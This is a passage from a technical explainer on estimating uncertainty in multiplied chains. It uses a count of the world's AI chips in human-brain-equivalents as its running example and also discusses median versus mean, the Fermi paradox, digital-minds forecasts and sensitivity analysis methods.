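The running example keeps 2 OOM because much of the spread in the brain figure comes from disagreement about what to count. In the simplest model, a spike adds one number to the receiving neuron's electrical state, which takes one FLOP. Another estimate that Carlsmith discusses allows at least 40 FLOP to capture how the synapse's response unfolds over 20 milliseconds. If the simple model is adequate, it is adequate for synapses throughout the brain, so the difference between the two estimates does not average out.

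The number of brain-equivalents depends heavily on the FLOP per spike. With this input fixed at 1, the central C_brain is 1e14 and the world's chips supply about 70 million brain-equivalents, with a 90% range of 11 million to 440 million. With it fixed at 100, they supply about 700,000, with a 90% range of 110,000 to 4.4 million. The two ranges do not overlap, and the central result of 7 million falls between them.

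The choice of model can also change the other factors. Some simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith calculates that updating 1e14 to 1e15 synapses once per millisecond takes 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update. None of the three input ranges allows for this. Carlsmith also warns that published estimates based on spikes and synapses are "strongly correlated", because if the approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent estimates.

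These arguments justify a range wider than 1.22 OOM, but the choice of 2 OOM is a judgement that leaves some room for disagreement about the model. An estimator who explicitly commits to one model can reasonably use quadrature for the remaining quantities. It is also reasonable to use quadrature to combine the uncertainty in the brain figure with that in the hardware inputs, since a mistake about synapses has no obvious connection to a mistake about chip sales.

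### Inputs that depend on one another

When two inputs tend to err together, the term 2ab no longer averages out to zero. For two multiplied inputs with half-widths h₁ and h₂, the combined half-width H follows from

H² = h₁² + h₂² + 2r·h₁·h₂

r is the correlation between the errors on the logarithmic scale. It ranges from −1, when one input is always too high in proportion to how far the other is too low, to +1, when both are always off in the same direction. If one of the inputs is a divisor, the last term changes sign. For two inputs with half-widths of 1 OOM each, the result is:

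| Correlation r | Half-width if both multiply (OOM) | Half-width if one divides (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.73 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 |

Correlation often comes from a shared source. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors against the same standard, whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. If the standard is off, all ten are off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm, rather than the 0.32 ohm that adding in quadrature would give.

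A similar problem arises in estimates of computing power. Epoch AI draws Google's own chips and its Nvidia chips independently and calls this a simplification. The errors could go in the same direction if the figures for Google as a whole are wrong, or in opposite directions if more spending on one type of chip means less on the other. Independent draws give a total of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents. With perfect positive correlation, Epoch AI's input ranges would give 4.0 to 6.1 million, and with perfect negative correlation 4.65 to 5.5 million. The independence assumption matters for a comparison between companies, but its effect would be negligible compared with the uncertainty about C_brain.

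JCGM recommends removing the correlation where possible by making the shared cause a separate input. Peak rate and utilisation, for example, are correlated when utilisation is calculated from a known working speed. If an estimator isn't sure whether a chip's work uses 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, the peak rate may be off by a factor of two. The utilisation is then off by the same factor in the other direction, so the product does not change. Giving the two independent ranges would overstate the uncertainty in the product. Using the working speed as the input avoids this problem.

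The brain's energy supply links two inputs of the brain chain. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, argues from metabolic data that an average above 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He regards even this limit as optimistic. Carlsmith quotes 1.8 spikes per second from the same source, Lennie (2003). The figures differ by 0.24 OOM, but either rules out the average of 100 spikes per second used in some older estimates of C_brain.

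This caps the firing rate and also ties it to the number of synapses, because every spike uses energy at each synapse it reaches. Sandberg reports a calculation by Karlheinz Meier that quantifies this link. With 100 billion neurons each firing once per second, the spikes themselves use 10 watts, and passing them on through 1e15 synapses uses another 10 watts, which takes up the brain's entire 20-watt supply. With 1e14 synapses, passing the spikes on would use only 1 watt, and the same supply could support about 1.8 spikes per second per neuron.

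The actual limit is tighter, because neurons and their supporting cells use energy even when they are silent. Sandberg puts the share needed to maintain their resting state at 38%, which leaves about 12 watts. On Meier's figures, that would support about 0.6 spikes per second in a brain with 1e15 synapses. The upper end of Carlsmith's range assumes 1e15 synapses and one spike per second, which would require more than 12 watts.

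In a simulation, the estimator can calculate each draw's energy use and discard the draws that exceed the limit. In a hand calculation, a negative correlation has roughly the same effect. With an illustrative r of −0.5, the combined half-width of synapses and firing rate falls from 0.71 to 0.5 OOM. The half-width of the whole brain chain falls only from 1.22 to 1.12 OOM, because the energy supply sets no comparable limit on the FLOP needed to represent a spike.

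### Whether errors cancel in a long chain

Independent errors partly cancel in a long chain, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. Long chains are often defended on this ground. If n inputs have the same half-width h, multiplying the extremes gives a combined half-width of n × h, while quadrature gives √n × h. The following figures assume a half-width of 0.5 OOM for each input.

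| Number of inputs | Sum of half-widths (OOM) | Quadrature (OOM) | Quadrature as share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 25% |

The share falls as the chain gets longer, but the total uncertainty still grows because each independent uncertain factor adds to it. A longer chain is better only if it replaces a poorly known quantity with several whose combined uncertainty is smaller.

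Splitting an input can make an estimate look more precise than it is. In the running example, utilisation has a half-width of 0.35 OOM. An estimator could split it into the share of time at work and the share of peak speed reached, give each a half-width of 0.175, and combine them in quadrature. The result would be 0.25 OOM, although no new data support the narrower range. Splitting utilisation into four factors in the same way would reduce the half-width to 0.175.

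Errors also fail to cancel when they tend in the same direction. If each of ten multiplied inputs is too high by about 26%, or 0.1 OOM, the result is too high by a factor of ten. JCGM advises correcting a known error of this kind instead of widening the range to cover it. An estimator who prefers round, generous figures at every step may not notice the bias, and adding the errors in quadrature will not reveal it.

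## Choosing between a central value and a range

The calculation above gave a 90% range of about 70,000 to 800 million brain-equivalents. An estimator who can report only one number has to pick a central value, and the usual candidates run from about 2,000 to 400 million.

### Four central values

The true value is as likely to lie above the median as below it. The mean is the ordinary average, which in a simulation is the sum of the results divided by the number of draws. The mode is the value where the probability per unit of the quantity is highest. The geometric midpoint of a range is the square root of the product of its ends, which is its middle on a logarithmic scale.

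| Central value in the running example | Brain-equivalents | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2,000 | 99.8% |
| Median | 7 million | 50% |
| Geometric midpoint of the 90% range | 7 million | 50% |
| Mean | 400 million | 8% |

The geometric midpoint equals the median here only because the distribution is symmetric on a log scale. Suppose there is a 6% chance that C_brain exceeds 1e21 FLOP/s, the case that lowered the bottom of the range to seven brain-equivalents or fewer. The geometric midpoint then falls to about 70,000, while the median falls only to 5.6 million.

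The mode of a distribution this wide depends on the scale, so it is misleading to call it the most likely value, as people often do. The probability per order of magnitude peaks at 7 million, but on the ordinary scale, the probability per single brain-equivalent peaks at 2,000, which is below the entire 90% range. The peaks differ because an order of magnitude near 2,000 contains far fewer whole numbers than one near 7 million.

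### How far the mean lies above the median

Suppose C_brain were either 1e14 or 1e16 FLOP/s, with equal odds. The world's chips would then supply either 70 million or 700,000 brain-equivalents. Each differs by a factor of ten from 7 million, the result for 1e15 FLOP/s, but their average is about 35 million because the high case is 63 million above that result and the low case is only 6.3 million below it.

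The same effect has an exact size for a lognormal distribution. Let s be the standard deviation in OOM, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which a draw lies above the median. The draw then equals the median times 10^(sz). Since 10 is e^2.303, this is the median times e^(kz), with k = 2.303s. The bell curve gives each z a weight proportional to e^(−z²/2), so the mean depends on the product of the two, whose exponent is

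kz − z²/2 = k²/2 − (z − k)²/2

The last term describes a bell curve of the same shape centred on k instead of 0. Its total weight is still 1, so the average of e^(kz) is e^(k²/2). In powers of ten, this becomes

Mean ÷ median = 10^(1.15s²)

Similarly, converting probability per OOM into probability per unit means dividing by the value, which puts the mode k standard deviations below the median. The median is therefore 10^(2.30s²) times the mode.

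| s (OOM) | Mean ÷ median | Median ÷ mode | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 28% |
| 1 | 14 | 200 | 12% |
| 1.236 (running example) | 57 | 3,300 | 8% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1.6 billion | 1% |

When s is below about half an order of magnitude, the choice between mean and median hardly matters for a rough estimate. Above that, the gap between them widens very quickly because s is squared in the exponent.

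### Why the mean depends on the least certain inputs

The derivation also shows that half the mean comes from draws more than k standard deviations above the median. In the running example k is 2.85, so these are about one draw in 450. Half the mean also comes from draws with a C_brain below about 4e11 FLOP/s, which is less than half the lowest estimate in AI Impacts' survey.

Nobody has evidence for the shape of the distribution that far out. The estimator chose a range for C_brain from 1e13 to 1e17 and assumed a lognormal shape, which determines the rest of the distribution. Other shapes leave the median at 7 million but change the mean considerably.

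| Shape for C_brain | Meaning of 1e13 and 1e17 | Mean number of brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 5th and 95th percentiles | 400 million |
| Triangular | 5th and 95th percentiles | 150 million |
| Log-uniform | 5th and 95th percentiles | 130 million |
| Log-uniform | Absolute limits | 87 million |
| Triangular | Absolute limits | 37 million |

The mean is also harder to estimate by simulation. With 100,000 draws, its standard error is about 18%, compared with about 1% for the median. A run of 1,000 draws will usually underestimate the mean, because half of the mean comes from values so rare that the run contains only two or three of them.

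### Dividing by an average

Putting the mean of each input into the chain does not give the mean number of brain-equivalents, because the chain includes a division. The method works for multiplying independent inputs but not for dividing them. The mean of C_brain is about 5e16 FLOP/s, and the mean computing rate of the hardware is about 8e21 FLOP/s. Dividing the hardware mean by the C_brain mean gives 160,000 brain-equivalents, while the true mean is 2,500 times larger.

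The error arises because the mean count depends mostly on low values of C_brain, which barely affect the mean of C_brain. If C_brain is equally likely to be 1e14 or 1e16, its mean is about 5e15, and dividing by that mean gives 1.4 million brain-equivalents instead of 35 million. To get the correct mean count, the estimator has to divide within each draw and then average the results.

The same problem arises with the inverse estimate, the number of H100s needed to match one brain, which has a median of 2.3 and a mean of about 130. Dividing 16 million chips by that mean gives about 120,000 brain-equivalents, but the mean number of brain-equivalents is 400 million. The medians are consistent, since dividing 16 million by 2.3 gives the median of about 7 million brain-equivalents.

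### Shiller's forecasts: different uses dominate the median and the mean

Shiller's December 2025 forecasts show that the choice of central value can affect more than the size of the answer. They count "digital minds", which Shiller defines by observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence. This definition leaves open whether such systems have experiences. The calculation has uncertainties similar to those in a count of brain-equivalents.

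One approach starts from uses such as virtual friends, tutors, office workers and characters in simulations. For each use, a Monte Carlo model draws a launch date, the number of potential customers, the share who adopt the product, the growth of that share, the number of units per customer and the fraction of products that would count as digital minds. Some draws contain no product, including half of those for robot pets.

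The other approach starts from hardware. It multiplies the world's computing capacity by the share that runs digital minds and divides by the computing rate of one mind. For 2030, the moderate scenario assumes 6.2e23 FLOP/s, a share of 0.01% and 1.4e12 FLOP/s per mind, based on a small language model, Llama-2 7B. The optimistic scenario assumes faster hardware growth and a share of 0.1%.

| Estimate of digital minds | 2030 | 2035 |
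|---|---|---|
| From uses, medians added up | 4.8 million | 253 million |
| From uses, means added up | 265 million | 2.5 billion |
| From uses, 97.5th percentiles added up | 2.3 billion | 20 billion |
| From hardware, moderate | 44 million | 532 million |
| From hardware, optimistic | 508 million | 13.8 billion |

In the use-based forecast for 2030, the mean is 55 times the median, close to the ratio in the running example. Only the row of means gives a true total, because means add up whether or not the uses are related, while medians and percentiles generally don't. Suppose each of ten unrelated uses has a 40% chance of producing a billion digital minds and otherwise produces none. The median for each use is zero, so the medians sum to zero, but the median of the total is four billion. Adding the 97.5th percentiles usually overstates the total's 97.5th percentile, for the same reason that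 multiplying the extremes gives too wide a range.

Shiller attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, so the hardware-based figures are not medians or means either. These figures depend heavily on the computing rate assumed for one mind. With Shiller's human-brain figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, the moderate scenario for 2030 gives about 62,000 digital minds instead of 44 million.

Consumer products (virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters) dominate the use-based forecast at the median. At the mean, the largest contributions come from participants in simulations and from AI systems that do the work of researchers and office employees. For virtual employees in 2040, the median is zero, the mean is 539 million and the 97.5th percentile is about 4.5 billion. Shiller thinks it quite possible that AI will do office work without the traits of a digital mind, in which case the count is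 zero. If it does have those traits, the count could be very large, because the human population limits demand for research less tightly than demand for friends.

A regulator who looked only at medians would prepare for companion products and might ignore virtual employees, while one who looked only at means would focus on simulations and office work, which may never involve digital minds. Shiller concludes that policymakers can't assume the numbers will stay negligible, but also can't confidently plan for a particular number.

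### *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*

The Fermi paradox is an example of how a central value can hide a large probability. The huge number of stars seems to make other civilisations almost certain, yet we have found no sign of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this apparent conflict comes from multiplying single best guesses.

Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Taking the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a probability of one in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If that probability were exact, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7e-44. When they drew the factors at random instead, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

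Including the uncertainty leaves the mean number of civilisations at 100, because the factors are independent and only multiplied. But the median is only about nine, and a good part of the distribution lies below one. A reader given only the mean, even a correct one, would not learn that the galaxy might well be empty.

Sandberg and colleagues use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. They give six of the factors log-uniform distributions.

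| Factor | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of habitable planets where life begins | From a lognormal rate with a standard deviation of 50 OOM |
| Share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of intelligent civilisations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
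| Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Sandberg and colleagues set the median rate for the origin of life at one event per habitable planet because this makes an empty galaxy a less likely result. They also ran a version that draws each factor's value at random from published estimates.

| Result | Their own distributions | Published estimates, resampled |
|---|---|---|
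| Mean of N | 27 million | 53 million |
| Median of N | 0.32 | 100 |
| Probability that N is below 1 | 52% | 30% |
| Probability that N is below 1e-10 | 38% | 10% |

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. It treats an N below 1 as meaning that humanity is probably alone in the galaxy, and an N below 1e-10 as meaning that it is alone in the observable universe. Someone who saw only the mean of 27 million would conclude that the galaxy is full of civilisations, although in the model it is slightly more likely than not that there are no others.

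### Objections to the input distributions

The result depends mostly on the factor for the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues show that the probabilities are still 41% and 32% when every other factor is fixed at its most optimistic published value. They justify the wide distribution with some chemical models in which the chance of forming a working molecule falls exponentially with its size, so moderate uncertainty about the size becomes uncertainty of hundreds of OOM about the rate.

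That argument supports a very wide distribution but does not establish a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, the same calculation gives a probability of about 30% that N is below 1, but less than 1% that it is below 1e-10. If the share of planets where life begins is instead log-uniform from 0.01 to 1, the probabilities are about 20% and exactly zero, because the lowest possible N is then 1e-7. The claim that humanity could easily be alone in the galaxy therefore holds up fairly well under narrower inputs, but the claim about the observable universe does not.

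Another objection is that the share of planets with life can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so widening the distribution mostly adds very small values. If an estimator widened the range after the discovery of a new possible route to life, the discovery could make life seem rarer. This is a good reason not to widen ranges mechanically, but it doesn't restore the paradox, which requires evidence that very small values are wrong.

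Lineweaver and Davis (2002) looked for such evidence in the early appearance of life on Earth. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that their analysis started from a uniform distribution for the probability of life. This distribution assigns only a 0.1% prior chance to probabilities below one in a thousand, so it is less neutral than it looks. Sandberg and colleagues add that observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began, which weakens the evidence from Earth's history.

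The factors may also depend on one another. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) includes the extreme case in which three of the probabilities are always equal. Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as independent. They tested two physical causes of correlation, gamma-ray bursts and the spread of life between planets, and found only modest effects.

The distribution in Brian Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) is less optimistic. It spreads probability over an even wider span of very small values, and implies only a 15% chance that life has arisen on any other planet in the universe. The exact probabilities thus depend on the choice of distribution, but the toy example, where the inputs are known by construction, is enough to show why we shouldn't rely on single best guesses.

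### When one number is enough

A central value is easy to read and compare with other estimates, and it is often enough for a first screening. If simulating a brain's cell chemistry takes 1e25 FLOP/s, the world's chips fall short of one brain by a factor of about 1,400. The hardware ranges span less than a factor of three in either direction, so an estimator who accepts the 1e25 figure can conclude without a range that the chips are insufficient.

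Comparisons can also omit the range of an uncertain input that both sides share. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the operating chips at the end of 2025, and at equal utilisation they would supply about 18% of the brain-equivalents whether C_brain is 1e13 or 1e17. Giving each company a range spanning four orders of magnitude would make a fairly precise comparison look very uncertain.

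A range is needed when different values within it would lead to different decisions. It also matters when an error in one direction would do much more harm than an equal error in the other. Someone preparing for the largest plausible count needs the upper end, and someone relying on a minimum capacity needs the lower end. If a decision depends on whether the value passes a threshold, the estimator needs the probability of passing it as well as the range.

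| Purpose | Figure to use | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting one typical figure | Median | 7 million |
| Adding up costs or benefits proportional to the count | Mean | 400 million, if the lognormal tail is right |
| Comparing two stocks of chips | Ratio of the computing rates | C_brain cancels out |
| Preparing for a high count | Upper end of the range | 800 million |
| Relying on a minimum capacity | Lower end of the range | 70,000 |

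The mean is correct only if costs or benefits keep growing in proportion to the count. Suppose each brain-equivalent could replace one person's routine calculations, so that capacity beyond 8 billion brain-equivalents had no use. Counting every higher draw as 8 billion would lower the mean from 400 million to about 200 million and leave the median at 7 million.

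## What one-to-one sensitivity analysis shows and what it misses

One-to-one sensitivity doesn't show which input to improve first. It means that doubling an input doubles the result, which is true of every input in a chain of multiplied inputs, including those the estimator knows almost exactly. Many estimators nevertheless report it for a single input as a reason to improve that one.

### Why every input has the same elasticity

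The elasticity of a result with respect to an input is the percentage change in the result when the input rises by 1%. On logarithmic scales it is the slope of the result against the input. With N for the number of brain-equivalents, n for the number of chips, r for the peak rate, u for utilisation and C for C_brain, the logarithmic form of the running example is

log N = log n + log r + log u − log C

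If log u rises by some amount, log N rises by the same amount, so the slope is 1. The slope is also 1 for n and r, and it is −1 for C. These slopes, or elasticities, do not depend on the values or ranges in the running example, and they would be the same however precisely each input were known. Sharma's description of sensitivity to hardware efficiency as one-to-one therefore follows from the formula alone.

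Elasticities are informative when a formula contains a sum or a power. A squared input has an elasticity of 2. In a total over several chipmakers, each one's elasticity equals its share of the total, so a 1% error in the count for a company with a tenth of the chips changes the total by 0.1%. Cooling losses also enter through a sum. At a PUE of 1.3, raising the losses by a tenth, from 30% to 33%, lowers the result by only 2.3%.

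### What equal elasticities are good for

One-to-one sensitivities make an estimate quick to update. If a later count is 40 million operating H100-equivalents instead of 16 million, the estimator can multiply the original 7 million brain-equivalents by 2.5 to get about 18 million, without redoing the rest of the calculation.

One-to-one sensitivities also help explain why two estimates differ. Suppose a second estimator uses the 16-bit peak rate, a utilisation of 0.35 and a C_brain of 1e16, and gets 560,000 brain-equivalents instead of 7 million. The peak rate contributes −0.30 OOM to the difference, utilisation +0.19 and C_brain −1.00, which add up to the whole gap of −1.11 OOM. Since C_brain accounts for most of the gap, the two estimators can focus on that rather than the hardware.

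The most practical use of one-to-one sensitivity analysis is finding mistakes in a spreadsheet. The estimator doubles each input in turn and checks that the result exactly doubles or halves.

| Result after doubling one input | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| No change | A typed-in number has replaced the link to the input |
| Four times as large | The formula uses the input twice |
| Larger, when the input should be a divisor | The formula multiplies where it should divide |
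| Larger, but less than doubled | The formula adds something to the input |

This test can reveal that a spreadsheet applies the operating lag twice, but only if the spreadsheet calculates the lag both times. If it multiplies 20 million chips sold by the share in operation, and multiplies by that share again further down, halving the share cuts the result to a quarter instead of a half. If somebody typed in 16 million as the starting figure, with the share already applied, halving the share only halves the result, and the test misses the error.

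*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) recommends sensitivity analysis for this kind of quality control, because a strong dependence on a supposedly irrelevant input may reveal a coding error. It adds that modellers usually find such an error when they vary all of a model's inputs together.

### Shares of variance

To rank the inputs, the estimator has to combine the elasticities with the ranges. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation. When the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up to that of log N, as in quadrature, so each input has a definite share of the total. With 90% ranges of the same shape, the squared half-widths give the same shares:

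Share for utilisation = 0.35² ÷ (0.1² + 0.35² + 2²) = 0.1225 ÷ 4.1325 ≈ 3%

| Input | Elasticity | Brain-equivalents across the input's range | Share of variance (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 | 5.7 million to 8.8 million | 0.2% |
| Peak rate | 1 | 7 million, fixed by definition | 0% |
| Utilisation | 1 | 3.2 million to 16 million | 3% |
| C_brain | −1 | 70,000 to 700 million | 97% |

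Tables this lopsided are common. In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that only a few of a system's inputs have much influence on any one output.

The shares depend on the ranges, so a reader who rejects a range would need to recalculate them. With the wider hardware ranges suggested earlier, 0.2 OOM for the chips and 0.5 for utilisation, C_brain's share would be 93%. If the half-width of C_brain were 1.22 OOM, the value from adding its own inputs in quadrature, its share would be 92%. Reasonable changes to these ranges would not alter the ranking of the inputs.

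Splitting an input changes how the table looks. If the estimator used the narrower brain range and listed the three brain inputs separately, FLOP per spike would account for 61% of the variance, the number of synapses and the firing rate for 15% each, utilisation for 7.5% and the number of chips for 0.6%. Separate entries help the researcher see more specifically what to investigate, but dividing the brain figure into twenty parts could make utilisation look like the most important entry. A 2017 preprint of the review by Saltelli and colleagues therefore recommends that a sensitivity method be able to treat a group of inputs as one. Here the three brain inputs together account for 92% of the variance, however finely the estimator divides them.

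### The value of narrowing an input

Learning an input's exact value narrows the range of the result by less than the input's share of the variance. If the input accounts for a share S of the variance, the half-width of the range shrinks to √(1 − S) of what it was. Learning an input with 3% of the variance would therefore narrow the range by about 1.5%, and learning one with half the variance would narrow it by about 29%.

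| What the estimator learns | Half-width of the result (OOM) | 90% range for brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2.03 | 70,000 to 800 million |
| Exact number of chips | 2.03 | 70,000 to 800 million |
| Exact utilisation | 2.00 | 70,000 to 700 million |
| C_brain within 1 OOM instead of 2 | 1.06 | 600,000 to 80 million |
| Exact C_brain | 0.36 | 3 million to 16 million |

Perfect knowledge of utilisation is worth 0.03 OOM. Halving the half-width of C_brain is worth 0.97 OOM, about thirty times as much.

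The priorities change as knowledge improves. Once the half-width of C_brain is 1 OOM, utilisation accounts for 11% of the remaining variance. If that half-width fell to 0.35 OOM, further work on C_brain would help no more than equally successful work on utilisation. The variance shares also don't measure how hard each uncertainty is to reduce. Measuring the average utilisation of a large sample of data centres is feasible, but measurement can't settle the part of the disagreement about the brain that concerns what to count.

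Narrowing an input's range usually lowers its own share of the output variance and raises the others'. *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering* (2014) gives conditions under which this must happen when a formula is a product of functions of single inputs. It also gives an exception, in which halving an input's range raises its share, including interactions, from about 97% to 99%. The exception requires a function that bends in an unusual way on a logarithmic scale, and a plain chain of lognormal inputs has no such bend.

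### One-at-a-time charts

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the estimator sets one input to the low end of its range and then to the high end, while keeping the others at their central values, and records the two results. A tornado chart shows each input's two results as a horizontal bar, with the longest bar at the top.

To rank the inputs, a tornado chart has to vary each one across its full range, and all the ranges must cover the same probability. Saltelli and colleagues describe tornado charts, common in medicine, that instead vary every assumption by a fixed amount. If that amount is the same percentage for each input of a chain, the chart only repeats the elasticities. With changes of 20% either way, the bar for the number of chips runs from 5.6 to 8.4 million and the bar for C_brain from 5.9 to 8.8 million. The bars differ slightly because the estimate multiplies by the number of chips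 and divides by C_brain, not because of the evidence for either input.

The second choice is whether to use a linear or a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the bar for C_brain runs from 70,000 to 700 million, and the central result of 7 million sits only 1% of the way along it, so the lower two of the bar's four OOM are barely visible. The bar for utilisation is less than a fiftieth as long. On a logarithmic axis, the bars are 0.2, 0.7 and 4 OOM long, all centred on 7 million.

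Even then, the bars make the smaller inputs look more important than they are. Utilisation accounts for 14% of the total bar length but 3% of the variance, because variance depends on the square of the length. Printing each input's share of the variance beside its bar helps.

### Sobol indices and the choice of scale

Shares of variance have a general form that works for any formula, with or without logarithms. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' set out the full method in 1993. To find the first-order Sobol index of C_brain, the estimator fixes C_brain at one value, draws the other inputs many times and averages the results, then repeats this for many values of C_brain. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of all the results:

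First-order index = Var(E[N | C_brain]) ÷ Var(N)

The first-order index of C_brain is the fraction of the variance that the estimator could expect to remove by learning C_brain exactly. The total index also includes interactions, the effects of C_brain that depend on the values of other inputs.

On the logarithmic scale, the first-order indices of the running example are the shares given above, and there are no interactions. On the ordinary scale, the answer comes from a property of lognormal distributions. If the natural logarithm of a quantity has variance v, the variance of the quantity itself is (e^v − 1) times the square of its mean. With C_brain fixed, the average result is a constant divided by C_brain, which is also lognormal. The squared means are the same above and below the line and cancel, leaving

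First-order index of input i = (e^(v_i) − 1) ÷ (e^V − 1)

where v_i is the variance of the input's natural logarithm and V is the sum of these variances. In the running example they are 7.84 for C_brain, 0.24 for utilisation and 0.02 for the number of chips, so V is 8.10.

| Input | Share on the log scale | First-order index on the ordinary scale | Total index on the ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|---|
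| Number of chips | 0.2% | 0.0006% | 2% |
| Utilisation | 3% | 0.008% | 21% |
| C_brain | 97% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| Interactions | 0% | 23% | counted under each input involved |

The same input, with the same range, thus accounts for 3%, 0.008% or 21% of the uncertainty, and all three figures are correct. Raising utilisation from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about 1.3 billion brain-equivalents if C_brain is 1e13, 13 million if it is 1e15, and 130,000 if it is 1e17. The effect in brain-equivalents depends on the value of C_brain, so the two inputs interact. On the logarithmic scale, the same change adds 0.7 OOM whatever the value of C_brain.

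Readers therefore need to know the scale on which Sobol indices were calculated. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a study of how long groundwater stays underground, states that the indices change when the modeller takes logarithms of the output, but that similar trends can be expected on both scales. That expectation was reasonable for a result whose natural logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.42. In the running example the standard deviation is 2.85, and changing the scale preserves the order of the inputs but not the sizes of their indices.

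The variance on the ordinary scale has the same weakness as the mean, but more severely. Half of it comes from draws more than 5.7 standard deviations above the median. Only about one draw in 160 million is that high, typically with a C_brain near 1.6e8 FLOP/s. A simulation with 100,000 draws will almost never contain one, so its ordinary-scale indices will be wrong. The indices also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. If C_brain is log-uniform between hard limits of 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s, the first-order index of utilisation on the ordinary scale rises from 0.008% to 5.5%, while its share on the logarithmic scale stays near 3%.

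Some indices avoid the problem because they don't use the variance. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) describes the Cramér–von Mises index, which measures how much learning an input's value changes the probability that the result lies below each possible value. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the results, so the index is the same on either scale. In the running example it is about 83% for C_brain, 1.6% for utilisation and 0.1% for the number of chips. These figures don't add up to 100%, and few readers will know the index, so shares of variance on the logarithmic scale are still the better choice for a chain.

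### The case against varying one input at a time

Specialists in sensitivity analysis mostly regard one-at-a-time analysis as bad practice. To find out how common it is, Saltelli and colleagues searched Scopus for English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords. From about 6,000 results, they took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields. This gave 324 papers, because many belonged to several fields, and they kept the 280 that had a usable analysis.

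They conclude that 42% of these highly cited papers fail the elementary requirement to explore the possible combinations of inputs properly. Across all 280 papers, 34% varied one input at a time, 41% varied inputs together, and 25% had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear method. The 42% figure leaves out the unclear cases and counts a paper once for each of its fields. In their conclusion, they put the share of inadequate papers as high as 65% on a strict reading and just above 20% on the most generous one. They classified methods without recalculating anyone's results, so the review doesn't show how many of the papers ranked their inputs wrongly.

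Saltelli and Annoni support this criticism with a geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If three inputs are represented as the three directions of a cube, with their central values in the middle, moving one input at a time reaches the centres of the faces but never the corners. All the tested points lie within the sphere that just fits inside the cube, and this sphere fills about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, so at least 99.75% of the combinations remain untested. Saltelli has called this "a state of total blindness" about what the model does when its inputs can move freely.

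The volume of the untested region matters only if results there can differ from what the one-at-a-time tests predict. In a pure chain they cannot, because the logarithm of the result at any corner is the central value plus the separate effects of the inputs. Three one-at-a-time tests therefore determine the result for every combination. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis for linear models, and a chain is linear once the estimator takes logarithms. The criticism applies much more strongly to clearly nonlinear models, which 61% of the papers in their review used.

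In the running example, a one-at-a-time analysis over full ranges ranks the inputs correctly, but it can't replace an uncertainty analysis. Some papers in the review took the lowest and highest results from one-at-a-time tests as the range of the result. In the running example, this method would give 70,000 to 700 million brain-equivalents, which is close to the correct 90% range only because a single input dominates. In a chain of ten inputs with half-widths of 0.5 OOM each, it would give a half-width of 0.5 OOM, when the correct value is 1.58 OOM. One-at-a-time tests also miss the running example's joint extremes of about 25,000 and 2 billion brain-equivalents.

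The defence also depends on the inputs being independent. Razavi and colleagues warn that nearly all applications assume this and that ignoring correlations can falsify the results. They distinguish correlation, which concerns how the inputs vary together, from interaction, which concerns how the formula combines them. A pure chain has no interactions on the logarithmic scale, but its inputs may well be correlated. In the earlier case of a chip with a known working speed but an unknown number format, a one-at-a-time chart would show a 0.3 OOM bar for the peak rate and another for utilisation, even though their product is certain.

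### A memory limit

One-to-one sensitivity holds only until a different resource becomes the limit. A brain in software would need memory as well as arithmetic, but the running example counts only arithmetic.

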